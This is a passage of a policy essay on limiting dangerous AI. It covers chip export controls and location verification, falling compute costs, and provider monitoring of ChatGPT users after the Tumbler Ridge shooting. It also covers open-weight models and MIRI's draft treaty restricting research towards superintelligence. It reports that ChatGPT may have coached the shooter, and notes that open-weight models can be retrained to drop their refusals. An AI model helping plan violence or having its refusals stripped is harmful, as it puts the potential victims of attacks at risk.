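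An operator has to find out who ultimately owns each large customer, but it does not have to inspect what the customer computes. The rule would not cover the five people if they lived in Norway, or if they needed only 50 chips. It also withdrew a 2025 export classification for model weights, which the government had never enforced. Weights are much easier to move than chips, and they are now under less formal control than before.

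According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, although BIS has to administer it. The part of government that writes the rules can evidently change from one rule to the next.

### How to find a chip

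BIS has no reliable way to know where a chip ends up after it leaves the country, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number could be quite different, because researchers have to infer it from the schemes that investigators detected.

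The Chip Security Act is meant to help. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The bill was still not law in mid-November. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, which almost always passes, and expected a final text in December.

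The committee's version would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows periodic audits, certificates from a US company that keeps control of the chips, or a location check by timed signals, so the mechanism need not be a tracking device. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so an owner might move the evidence before the auditors arrive. A version submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June starts with an assessment of which mechanisms might work.

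The timed-signal check is the most interesting option:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends back the result.
3. The server confirms the signature, which only that chip should be able to produce, and measures how long the reply took.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within four milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most two milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least about 45 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip look farther away by adding delay, but can't make it look nearer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore describes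 the method as hard to fake, though much less precise than satellite positioning.

The location check depends on the key staying inside the chip. If a smuggler extracts it, an ordinary computer in Singapore can sign the server's numbers while the chip runs in Beijing, and the timing will still match Singapore. Extracting a key from well-designed hardware is difficult, but a design flaw shared by a whole product line could expose thousands of keys at once. The simple reliability arithmetic leaves out such shared failures. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet, in which case the regulator knows that something may be wrong but not where the chip has gone.

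CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, prefers timed signals to the alternatives in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), with physical inspections to follow up leads. Tavenner reports that in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. But CSET warns that timed signals have "significant shortcomings" and that policymakers have given these too little attention. It expects the checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but does not promise anything close to 99.99 per cent.

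### What the location gives away

A bare location check reveals little about a chip's owner. The landmark's operator learns which chip answered, roughly where it was and when it was connected. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's figure of about 20 miles for accuracy at best, which is too coarse to tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the act, says that such checks protect privacy without enabling government surveillance, and that seems about right for the location signal alone.

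The location signal isn't very useful alone. A regulator can only tell that a chip is in the wrong place if someone keeps a register of where every chip should be and updates it whenever one changes hands. Even a correct location can be misleading. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might be serving a US company or an intermediary with ties to China. A regulator needs to know who the customers are to tell these apart, which is why BIS keeps asking exporters for customers' names. Tracking chips therefore leads to collecting information about people, though so far only about the customers of large data centres.

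Nvidia has started to build part of this system itself. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia's staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this" while the industry's trade association was calling the bill's requirements potentially infeasible. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia gave no start date.

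The tool covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from signal delays and from data the servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). If the server data includes how hard the chips are working and how much power they draw, it also starts to show what kind of job they are running, since the classifiers Ansari describes identify AI training from similar signals.

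*Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a new head of compliance will answer to Nvidia's chief executive and board, so Nvidia will be checking its own paying customers. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers. This would help keep the checks honest, but a single body would still know where much of the world's AI hardware is. That knowledge alone would not let it switch anything off. Nvidia and the US government both have that power at the moment, because either can refuse the next shipment or licence.

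### Why start with chips

Despite these problems, chips are the least intrusive thing to control, because the regulator watches a few hundred industrial sites and almost nobody's home or correspondence. So few companies make the chips that a regulator can start with a few sets of sales records, and each chip costs as much as a car, so owners already have a reason to keep track of it. The largest training runs are also hard to hide. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, if each chip runs at 40 per cent of its rated speed. With cooling and networking, such a cluster might draw 45 megawatts.

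The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay and protect whistleblowers who report export violations to BIS (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025). An informant inside a smuggling ring may reveal more than many timed signals. Such tips matter because BIS has so little staff and money for the task that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a crackdown on smuggling as almost impossible.

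These advantages all depend on dangerous AI needing a lot of compute. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. A determined government could work on smuggling and weak enforcement, but would find better algorithms much harder to deal with.

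### How fast the control erodes

Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a training run that costs $100 million and uses 10²⁶ FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so a year later the same capability would take about a sixth of the compute. If the price of chip time also falls by 30 per cent a year, the cost of reaching that capability falls by a factor of 6 ÷ 0.7, or about 8.6, every year.

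| Years later | Cost of the run | FLOP needed | H100-equivalents for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | $11.7 million | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | $1.4 million | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 |
| 3 | $160,000 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |
| 4 | $19,000 | 7.7 × 10²² | 25 |

After three years, the run costs about as much as a small flat in many cities. If the 450,000 smuggled chips were all as good as H100s, they would be enough for 3,000 such runs at a time.

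Both rates are very uncertain. With a threefold annual gain in algorithms and a 15 per cent annual fall in chip prices, the run would still cost $2.3 million after three years. With a tenfold gain and a 40 per cent fall, it would cost $22,000. These assumptions are all fairly reasonable, yet the results differ a hundredfold. Chip prices can also rise when demand outruns supply. The algorithmic estimate covers the progress of developers as a whole, including techniques that may work only on large runs or that leading companies keep secret. The five people get those gains when somebody publishes or leaks them. They would also have to pay for data, staff and failed attempts, which the price of one successful run leaves out.

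Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10²⁶ operations as its reporting threshold, and California put the same number into its 2025 law on frontier models. A regulator who relied on that number alone would have missed most of that year's Claude models. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so chip controls can slow a company that wants to lead the field, but they do less to stop somebody from repeating what the leaders did three years ago.

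### Lower the threshold, follow the hardware home, or give up

A regulator could lower the threshold as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. After three years, it would have to monitor every run above about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. An international collaboration of researchers used roughly that much to train BLOOM in 2022. The rule would therefore cover universities and many small companies, nearly all of them harmless, and each would have to declare its projects or explain its electricity use. The November rule's threshold of 760 chips would have to fall to 150, and a year later to 25.

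Legislation may be too slow for this. If the Chip Security Act passes in December 2026 and the Commerce Secretary takes the full year, its first binding requirement will arrive about two and a half years after the bill was introduced. If the cost of a fixed capability falls 8.6-fold a year, it will fall more than 200-fold in that time. An agency that can change a number without consulting anyone could keep up better, which is an argument for giving it more discretion but also a good reason to worry about how it might use it.

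Lower thresholds also give people a reason to spread a training run over many sites. Training ordinarily needs very fast connections between chips, but researchers have found ways to train over much slower ones. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues (2023) had eight groups of machines each train a copy of a language model and only occasionally combine the results. This worked as well as conventional training with 1/500 of the communication. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar and colleagues (2024) then trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (fragments of text), using up to 14 servers at a time on three continents. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took 6 × 10²² FLOP.

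*Covenant-72B* (2026) went further, with 72 billion parameters, about 1.1 trillion tokens and participants who could join over the internet without anyone's permission. The same rule gives 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is roughly one two-hundredth of 10²⁶ but matches what the third year of the table requires. No site in such a run has to be large. BIS could perhaps argue that the sites count as linked data centres, but it would first have to find out that they were working together.

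These runs do not show that people could do the same on home computers. In this kind of training, each participant holds a complete copy of the model and its working data. For a model with 72 billion parameters, that takes about a terabyte of memory, while the best gaming cards have around 32 gigabytes. Splitting the model among many homes would avoid this limit, but the machines would then have to exchange far more data over slow connections. For now, scattered training mostly uses servers full of professional chips in different buildings, and those chips still appear in sales records.

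That protection has a limit too, because on the table's assumptions the fifth year's run needs only about four H100s, or on paper some 25 gaming cards. To stop such a run, a regulator would have to make gamers, film editors and small laboratories register their hardware, report every resale and perhaps answer location checks. A location signal accurate to 20 miles reveals almost nothing about a warehouse whose address is on file. But when a chip belongs to a private person, the register would record who owns a powerful computer, and the checks would show whenever that computer left town. Because graphics cards have so many innocent uses, the regulator could learn little from the register without also checking what people compute.

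The remaining option is to use chip controls to delay small actors rather than to stop them permanently. The length of the delay depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. If they become six times more efficient each year, 760 H100-equivalents could repeat a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within 90 days a little over two years after somebody first did it. With threefold annual gains, that takes almost three and a half years, and with tenfold gains about 20 months. These figures assume nobody publishes or steals the weights in the meantime. So a delay of a year or two, which is about what Toner would accept, seems achievable without tracking anyone's home computer, though it helps only if defenders use it.

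## Watching the users of hosted AI models

Most people who use advanced AI send requests to a model in someone else's data centre rather than owning chips that a regulator would want to track. The company that runs the model can read those requests. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, the public learned that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had read some of the attacker's conversations eight months earlier and not told the police.

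### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

DW reports that on 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June. Its abuse detection had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

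O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to judge whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. According to a news account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. Some thought the posts, which described scenarios of gun violence, pointed to real danger, but the company's leaders decided not to alert the authorities.

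OpenAI happened to meet with provincial officials the day after the attack. The province says the company did not mention its concerns at the meeting and asked for a police contact a day later, according to meadowlakeNOW's *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). O'Leary writes that once the attacker's name was public, OpenAI discovered she had also used a second account.

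The detection worked rather well. The software picked out one troubling user among hundreds of millions, and people read what she had written long before she acted. But the ban did not keep her off ChatGPT, and the threshold for calling the police was too high, at least in hindsight. According to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026), media reports in September suggested that ChatGPT had also coached her. If it did, the model's refusals failed too.

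British Columbia's government asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A call might have been enough, but the police would have needed grounds to act on posts that contained no imminent plan, and their response would have had to keep her from violence for eight months.

### What changed afterwards

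OpenAI now refers people more readily. Its staff can report a user who never mentions a target, a means or a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that under these criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She says the work on the criteria took place "several months" before her letter, which apparently puts it before the attack, but she doesn't mention OpenAI reviewing accounts it had already closed. She also promised a direct line to Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back.

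On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no breakdown of the referrals (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no baseline (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). The first regular report is due in 2027.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for users' content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 and 10 for the second half of 2025. In a single quarter, OpenAI volunteered information about users more often than governments had made such requests in the previous six months. A government normally needs legal process to get the content of somebody's chats, while the company can decide on its own to make a referral. The RCMP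 sought an order for the Tumbler Ridge data in March, according to CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026).

The law has changed less. Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot would have to break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The bill's text, reproduced in Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34*, does not specify when the operator should call the police. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains that operators would have to describe any protocols they have for notifying the police and disclose how often they do so. A new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on this, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social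 Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee on 5 December, with amendments to follow in the new year.

The courts may act first. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April and survivors filed another 30 in early September, according to The New York Times (2026). British Columbia sued in California on 21 September. All of these suits depend to some extent on a duty to warn the police, which no court has applied to an AI company, as Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. For now, a private company decides which of its users to report to the police.

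### How a provider finds misuse

A provider first screens conversations with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "harmless" and "possible violence". Classifiers can check every conversation, which human staff could not. According to Gizmodo, when ChatGPT's software detects someone planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to human reviewers, who can report an imminent threat to the police.

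Investigators also trace related accounts from a single lead. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with some AI-generated social media posts and ended with a ban on a cluster of accounts. But a careful group can divide its work among several companies. OpenAI warned in a February 2026 threat report that such groups may use different models at different stages, so one provider may see only a harmless-looking part of the plan. Providers could pool their records to see the whole plan, but somebody would then hold a record of what people ask every major AI company.

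Banned users can come back, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker and the operator in the chikungunya case both did. Checking identity documents would make it harder to return, but checking everyone's would attach a legal name to every question users asked, including embarrassing ones. Anthropic's preferred approach, which reserves the most powerful biological capabilities for trusted users, affects far fewer people. It would not have helped prevent the Tumbler Ridge attack, though, because a shooting doesn't require those capabilities.

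Deciding whether to refer a user to the police is hard because it requires predicting what the user will do. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter, compared with about 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. An abusive image is illegal in itself, so reporting it requires no such prediction. Violent conversations are usually legal, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that people also write about violence in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts.

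### A million false alarms

Suppose that one billion people use hosted models and that 1,000 of them are plotting serious violence. A classifier catches 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It finds 990 plotters, misses ten, and flags about one million innocent people. The classifier is very accurate by ordinary standards, but plotters are so rare that they make up only about one in 1,000 of the people it flags.

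Human review helps a great deal. Suppose reviewers recognise 90 per cent of the plotters they see and wrongly keep 1 per cent of the innocent people under suspicion, and a more senior team then does equally well with the remaining cases.

| Stage | Plotters remaining | Innocent people remaining | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the classifier | 990 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
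| After the first review | 891 | 10,000 | 1 in 12 |
| After the senior review | 802 | 100 | 8 in 9 |

At ten minutes for each flagged user, the first review would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for only about 100 people. The more serious problem is that strangers would read the private conversations of a million people who have done nothing wrong, many of them presumably novelists, or people who are frightened or ill. If the classifier wrongly flagged different users each year, reviewers would read the chats of about 1 per cent of all innocent users within a decade. These figures assume one verdict per user per year. If the 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate applied to each conversation instead, and people had 100 conversations a year, there would be 100 million false alarms that year.

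The table also assumes that the two teams make unrelated mistakes. If both read the same chat, a realistic piece of fiction will probably fool both. The senior team can do better only if it learns something new, such as what else the user has written, who they are or whether they own a gun. Each stage therefore covers fewer people but collects more information about each.

Whether that is good enough depends on the harm. Two reviews leave about 200 of the 1,000 plotters undetected. If the plotters were planning shootings, the police would save many lives by stopping even half of the rest. If they were all trying to make a pandemic virus, 200 misses would be far too many, and so would the ten that the classifier misses if all ten got the help they wanted.

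A provider can refuse a request for help with the virus without working out whether the user is a plotter. A mistaken refusal usually just delays and annoys an innocent person, while a mistaken referral may bring armed officers to their door, so it makes sense to refuse on weak suspicion and call the police only on strong suspicion. Very few people have a good reason to ask how to make a virus spread more easily, and a provider can vet those few. Requests about violence are harder to handle because so many people have innocent reasons to discuss it, but OpenAI is trying some refusals. In October it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, regardless of the user's age or reasons. It is also working on stricter limits for anyone the software predicts is under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent.

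OpenAI refers 200 people to the police each quarter, or about 800 a year, far fewer than the 10,900 who remain after one review in the example. Perhaps few plotters confide in ChatGPT, or perhaps reviewers dismiss many cases they should report. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many users OpenAI flags, how many it bans without telling the police, and how many referrals the police considered justified.

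The companies are now mostly under pressure to report more. Lawsuits by thirty-seven families and survivors over one failure to report give them a strong incentive, while someone they report needlessly may never find out. For social media services, Bill C-34 would forbid the operator to tell users that it had reported their content to the police. An opinion piece in The Epoch Times argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3 per cent of global revenue give AI companies every incentive to be cautious. That seems right, and for a company, being cautious is likely to mean reading and reporting more. In *Bill C-34* (2026), Department of Justice Canada accepts that the bill engages the rights to free expression and to protection from unreasonable searches.

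### Models that run at home

None of this applies to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, and they can also retrain the model to stop it refusing requests. Bill C-34 also appears to leave out models run this way, because its definition of a chatbot service, which Barry Sookman (2026) quotes, covers a system that "communicates over the Internet" and is publicly accessible through a website or application.

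The five people would presumably work this out after their first refusal, if not before, but many violent people won't. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, lost her account and used another one with the same company. Monitoring hosted models is therefore most likely to catch impulsive or careless people, and less likely to catch the patient, technically able groups that worry supporters of denial most.

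Governments could leave the gap open. Nobody would inspect anyone's computer, and researchers and small firms would keep models they can study and alter. But attackers could use the best open-weight model, so refusals by hosts would delay them by only months, and defenders would have to be ready by then.

They could instead stop new releases. This requires very little surveillance at first, because a recent open-weight model costs $100 million or more to train, according to Astral Codex Ten, and only a few companies can spend that much. Most such models are Chinese, so a US ban would achieve little unless China joined in. Plan A, a proposal for a US–Chinese agreement on AI, would ban the training of new open-weight models without searching for old ones. The ban would get harder to enforce as training became cheaper and far more people could afford it.

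A ban on releasing open-weight models would also make the monitoring of hosted models harder to avoid. At present, a person who doesn't want a company to read their chats can use an open-weight model that is nearly as good. As the old models fell behind, that person would have to choose between a poor model and a company that can read their chats, refuse their requests and report them. Even if nobody's computer were inspected, the ban would send nearly everyone to companies that see what they write. Plan A would offset this by requiring zero data retention for consumer services, but reviewers and the police would then lack the kind of record that OpenAI had in June 2025.

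The most intrusive choice is to search for existing copies. Removing them from public download sites would be fairly easy and would deter casual users, but private copies would be harder to find. When the US government temporarily halted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable in 2026, it could deal with the one company that controlled the model. No single company controls every copy of a published model. A model with 72 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 36 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick, and once encrypted it looks like any other encrypted file.

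To find such copies, a government would have to search homes or make every computer scan its files and report what it found. Most of the owners would be students, hobbyists and businesses. If ten million people had copies and 1,000 of them were planning to cause harm, 9,999 out of every 10,000 successful searches would expose someone harmless. A search that found 99 per cent of the copies would intrude on millions of people and still leave the model available to those who most wanted it, because anyone can make more from a single remaining copy.

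## MIRI's draft treaty and the policing of research

Preventing anyone from training a dangerous model would remove the need to search homes for copies of it. In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty meant to prevent such training. MIRI's leaders argue that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would kill everyone if built with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

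Scher and colleagues worry mainly about people losing control of AI, rather than about terrorists using it. But they think a superintelligence built by anyone, anywhere, would threaten everybody, so the treaty has to stop small actors as well as states and companies. It also has to work without a single failure, because they think the world would not survive one. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

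### Limits on training and chips

The draft bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models, and slightly less than the compute used to train leading open-weight models in 2025. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without asking permission.

Between those limits, developers would need permission. They would have to hand over all their code and training data to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the treaty, and use only techniques on its approved list. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. A Brazilian university that wanted to repeat BLOOM's training run, which used 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, would need the consent of two foreign governments. The agency could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

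The draft also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, but hope to prevent large improvements to them. The limit would not stop the five people from retraining such a model to remove its refusals. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, retraining a model with 72 billion parameters on ten million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the amount at which monitoring would begin. The treaty would keep future models from the five people, but they could still use the best open-weight model available on the day it was signed.

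The rules on chips exist to make the training limits enforceable. Owners of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to move it into a declared facility or have its site declared as one. They could keep their chips and use them remotely, but the agency would monitor that use through inspectors, cameras and power meters, and could order a site to switch off if it could not tell what the chips were doing. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

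### Finding the hidden chips

Governments would start with the largest clusters. The timetable gives them one day to find and begin monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents, ten days for those above 1,000, and 100 days for those above 100. They would have up to two years for clusters between 16 and 100, although the treaty text elsewhere gives countries 120 days to declare everything.

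The first of these steps looks realistic. A site with more than 10,000 chips has its own electrical substation and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Inspectors could visit aluminium smelters to check that none has become a data centre. Sales records from chip and server makers would help find medium-sized clusters.

Small clusters are much harder to find. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues rate satellites and electricity monitoring as no help at that size. The methods they rate as very useful for police searching their own country are compulsory reporting, payments to owners who hand chips over, black-market monitoring, and sting operations in which officers pose as buyers or sellers. So even the search for hardware shifts from watching buildings to watching people as clusters get smaller.

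A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. The treaty allows up to 20 of these per country per year, but the whole Executive Council must agree to each one. At first the council consists of only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model, a country has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though no country has yet requested one.

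### Why the treaty covers ideas

The two training limits are a factor of 100 apart. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability a hundredfold, anybody may train an AI as capable as one the treaty bans today, without asking permission. A person could then do it in a week with 16 H100s, or in four months with one.

| Yearly gain in algorithms | Time until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ | If progress is half as fast | If progress is ten times slower |
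|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 42 years |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 26 years |
| Tenfold | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, which is older and lower than the sixfold estimate from 2025. On either estimate, limits on chips alone would work for a few years, while the treaty is supposed to last for decades. The agency could keep lowering the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. In their commentary on the draft, Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and call it "certainly not morally desirable". Their case for restricting research is therefore partly about liberty, since it would be better to watch some tens of thousands of specialists than everyone who owns a graphics card.

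Progress may also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A regulator would see a steady trend coming but might get no warning of a jump. Somebody could also invent a kind of AI that needs few chips.

Some evidence counts against policing research. Researchers developed about half of the innovations in two well-known models on very small clusters, but many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one. Scher, who followed up the treaty with a paper on verification in June 2026, cites a finding that several of the most important advances bring different benefits at different scales. A researcher who wanted to confirm that such an idea worked would need a lot of chips and would be easier to find. Nobody has settled what share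 of advances need large tests, but if most do, chip controls already slow algorithmic progress a good deal, and the case for policing research is weaker.

### What the treaty would ban

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically cut the compute it needs;
- ways of training across scattered sites, or of evading the compute limits;
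- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The research on distributed training that produced DiLoCo, INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B would fall under the second heading. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists a separate paper on how far such training threatens controls on compute. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

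A version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's leaders, is broader. Its Article VIII covers any improvement in the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use", training methods suited to consumer hardware, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Under that wording, a student who found a way to run a chatbot on less electricity might be doing restricted research.

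The agency would classify restricted research as either "controlled", which researchers could do under supervision, or "banned". Countries would also have to prevent people from helping with banned research, and the draft's list of ways to help includes funding, teaching and publishing.

The line between permitted and restricted research would be hard to draw. Suppose a hospital team trains a model to read scans and finds a way to do it with a tenth of the data. The draft encourages medical projects like this one, but the same method might work for a general-purpose model, and the team may not know whether it does. Someone would have to decide whether the method is restricted before the team could safely share it.

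That decision would fall to the agency's Research Controls division, which has a representative from each member country. The division could interpret the categories and propose changes to them, and researchers could ask it for a ruling. In an urgent case, the agency's director-general could change the categories immediately for up to 30 days. Keeping the change longer would require approval from the Executive Council, where each member has a veto. This is a safeguard, since neither Washington nor Beijing could permanently ban a field without the other, but together they could ban it for everyone. The draft lets countries dispute a decision but gives individual researchers no court of appeal, though national law might provide one.

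### Interviews, monitoring and prison

Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in fields close to the restricted research, explain the rules and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had done this research or now worked close to it, and a representative of the researcher's home country could sit in to prevent misconduct. Officials would also track where these people worked. Auditors from the two countries would work inside some organisations, including former AI companies.

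Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Attendance at the main AI conferences is about 70,000, and tens of millions of people know the basics. If the authorities watched 30,000 researchers, 60 teams doing two interviews each per working day could interview every researcher once a year. That would take far fewer people than Bostrom's panopticon, which might need eight million officers.

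Interviews only help if officials can tell who is lying. Suppose that 30 of the 30,000 researchers are secretly doing banned work, and that a lie detector catches 80 per cent of liars and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest people. The test would flag 24 violators and about 3,000 innocent researchers. Scher notes that scientists have not established polygraphs as reliable screening tools, but thinks that even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. The innocent researchers might then face search warrants.

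Scher's paper lists 28 possible mechanisms, and some go well beyond the draft treaty. Researchers might have to register their plans and submit results for review before publishing them. Their work computers could run monitoring software, and some might have to work in secure rooms without their phones. Undercover agents could offer them jobs on fake secret projects to see who accepts. Scher does not endorse every mechanism and warns that governments could misuse them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

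The treaty leaves penalties to national law but requires them to be enough to deter people. The commentary adds that they may need to be severe, and cites the fines and imprisonment under American nuclear law. A footnote suggests that countries might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The commentary also suggests paying researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. As a last resort, other members could use sabotage or air strikes against a country that refused to stop a dangerous project.

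Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Progress might fall less than effort, since many researchers now pursue the same ideas. The people who carried on would also be those least deterred by the law.

AI systems that do research are a bigger problem for the plan. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter. By June 2026, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, when any agreement came into force. Interviewing 30,000 people would then miss most of the researchers. The authorities would instead have to check what AI models were working on, and one of Scher's mechanisms is to run classifiers over all user prompts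 and model responses on every monitored chip. A control designed to spare ordinary people would then scan their conversations with AI, much as companies that host models already do, but for an international authority.

### Whistleblowers

Both papers rely heavily on informants, who are cheap and need no new technology. The draft protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, and any family members and close associates put at risk by the report. Employers could not sack or sue them, non-disclosure agreements would not bind them, and a country that jailed or threatened them would be violating the treaty. They could report anonymously, and member countries would offer them asylum and safe passage.

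The draft includes no payments to informants, since countries might see them as bribing their citizens to defect. Scher views payment more favourably and cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

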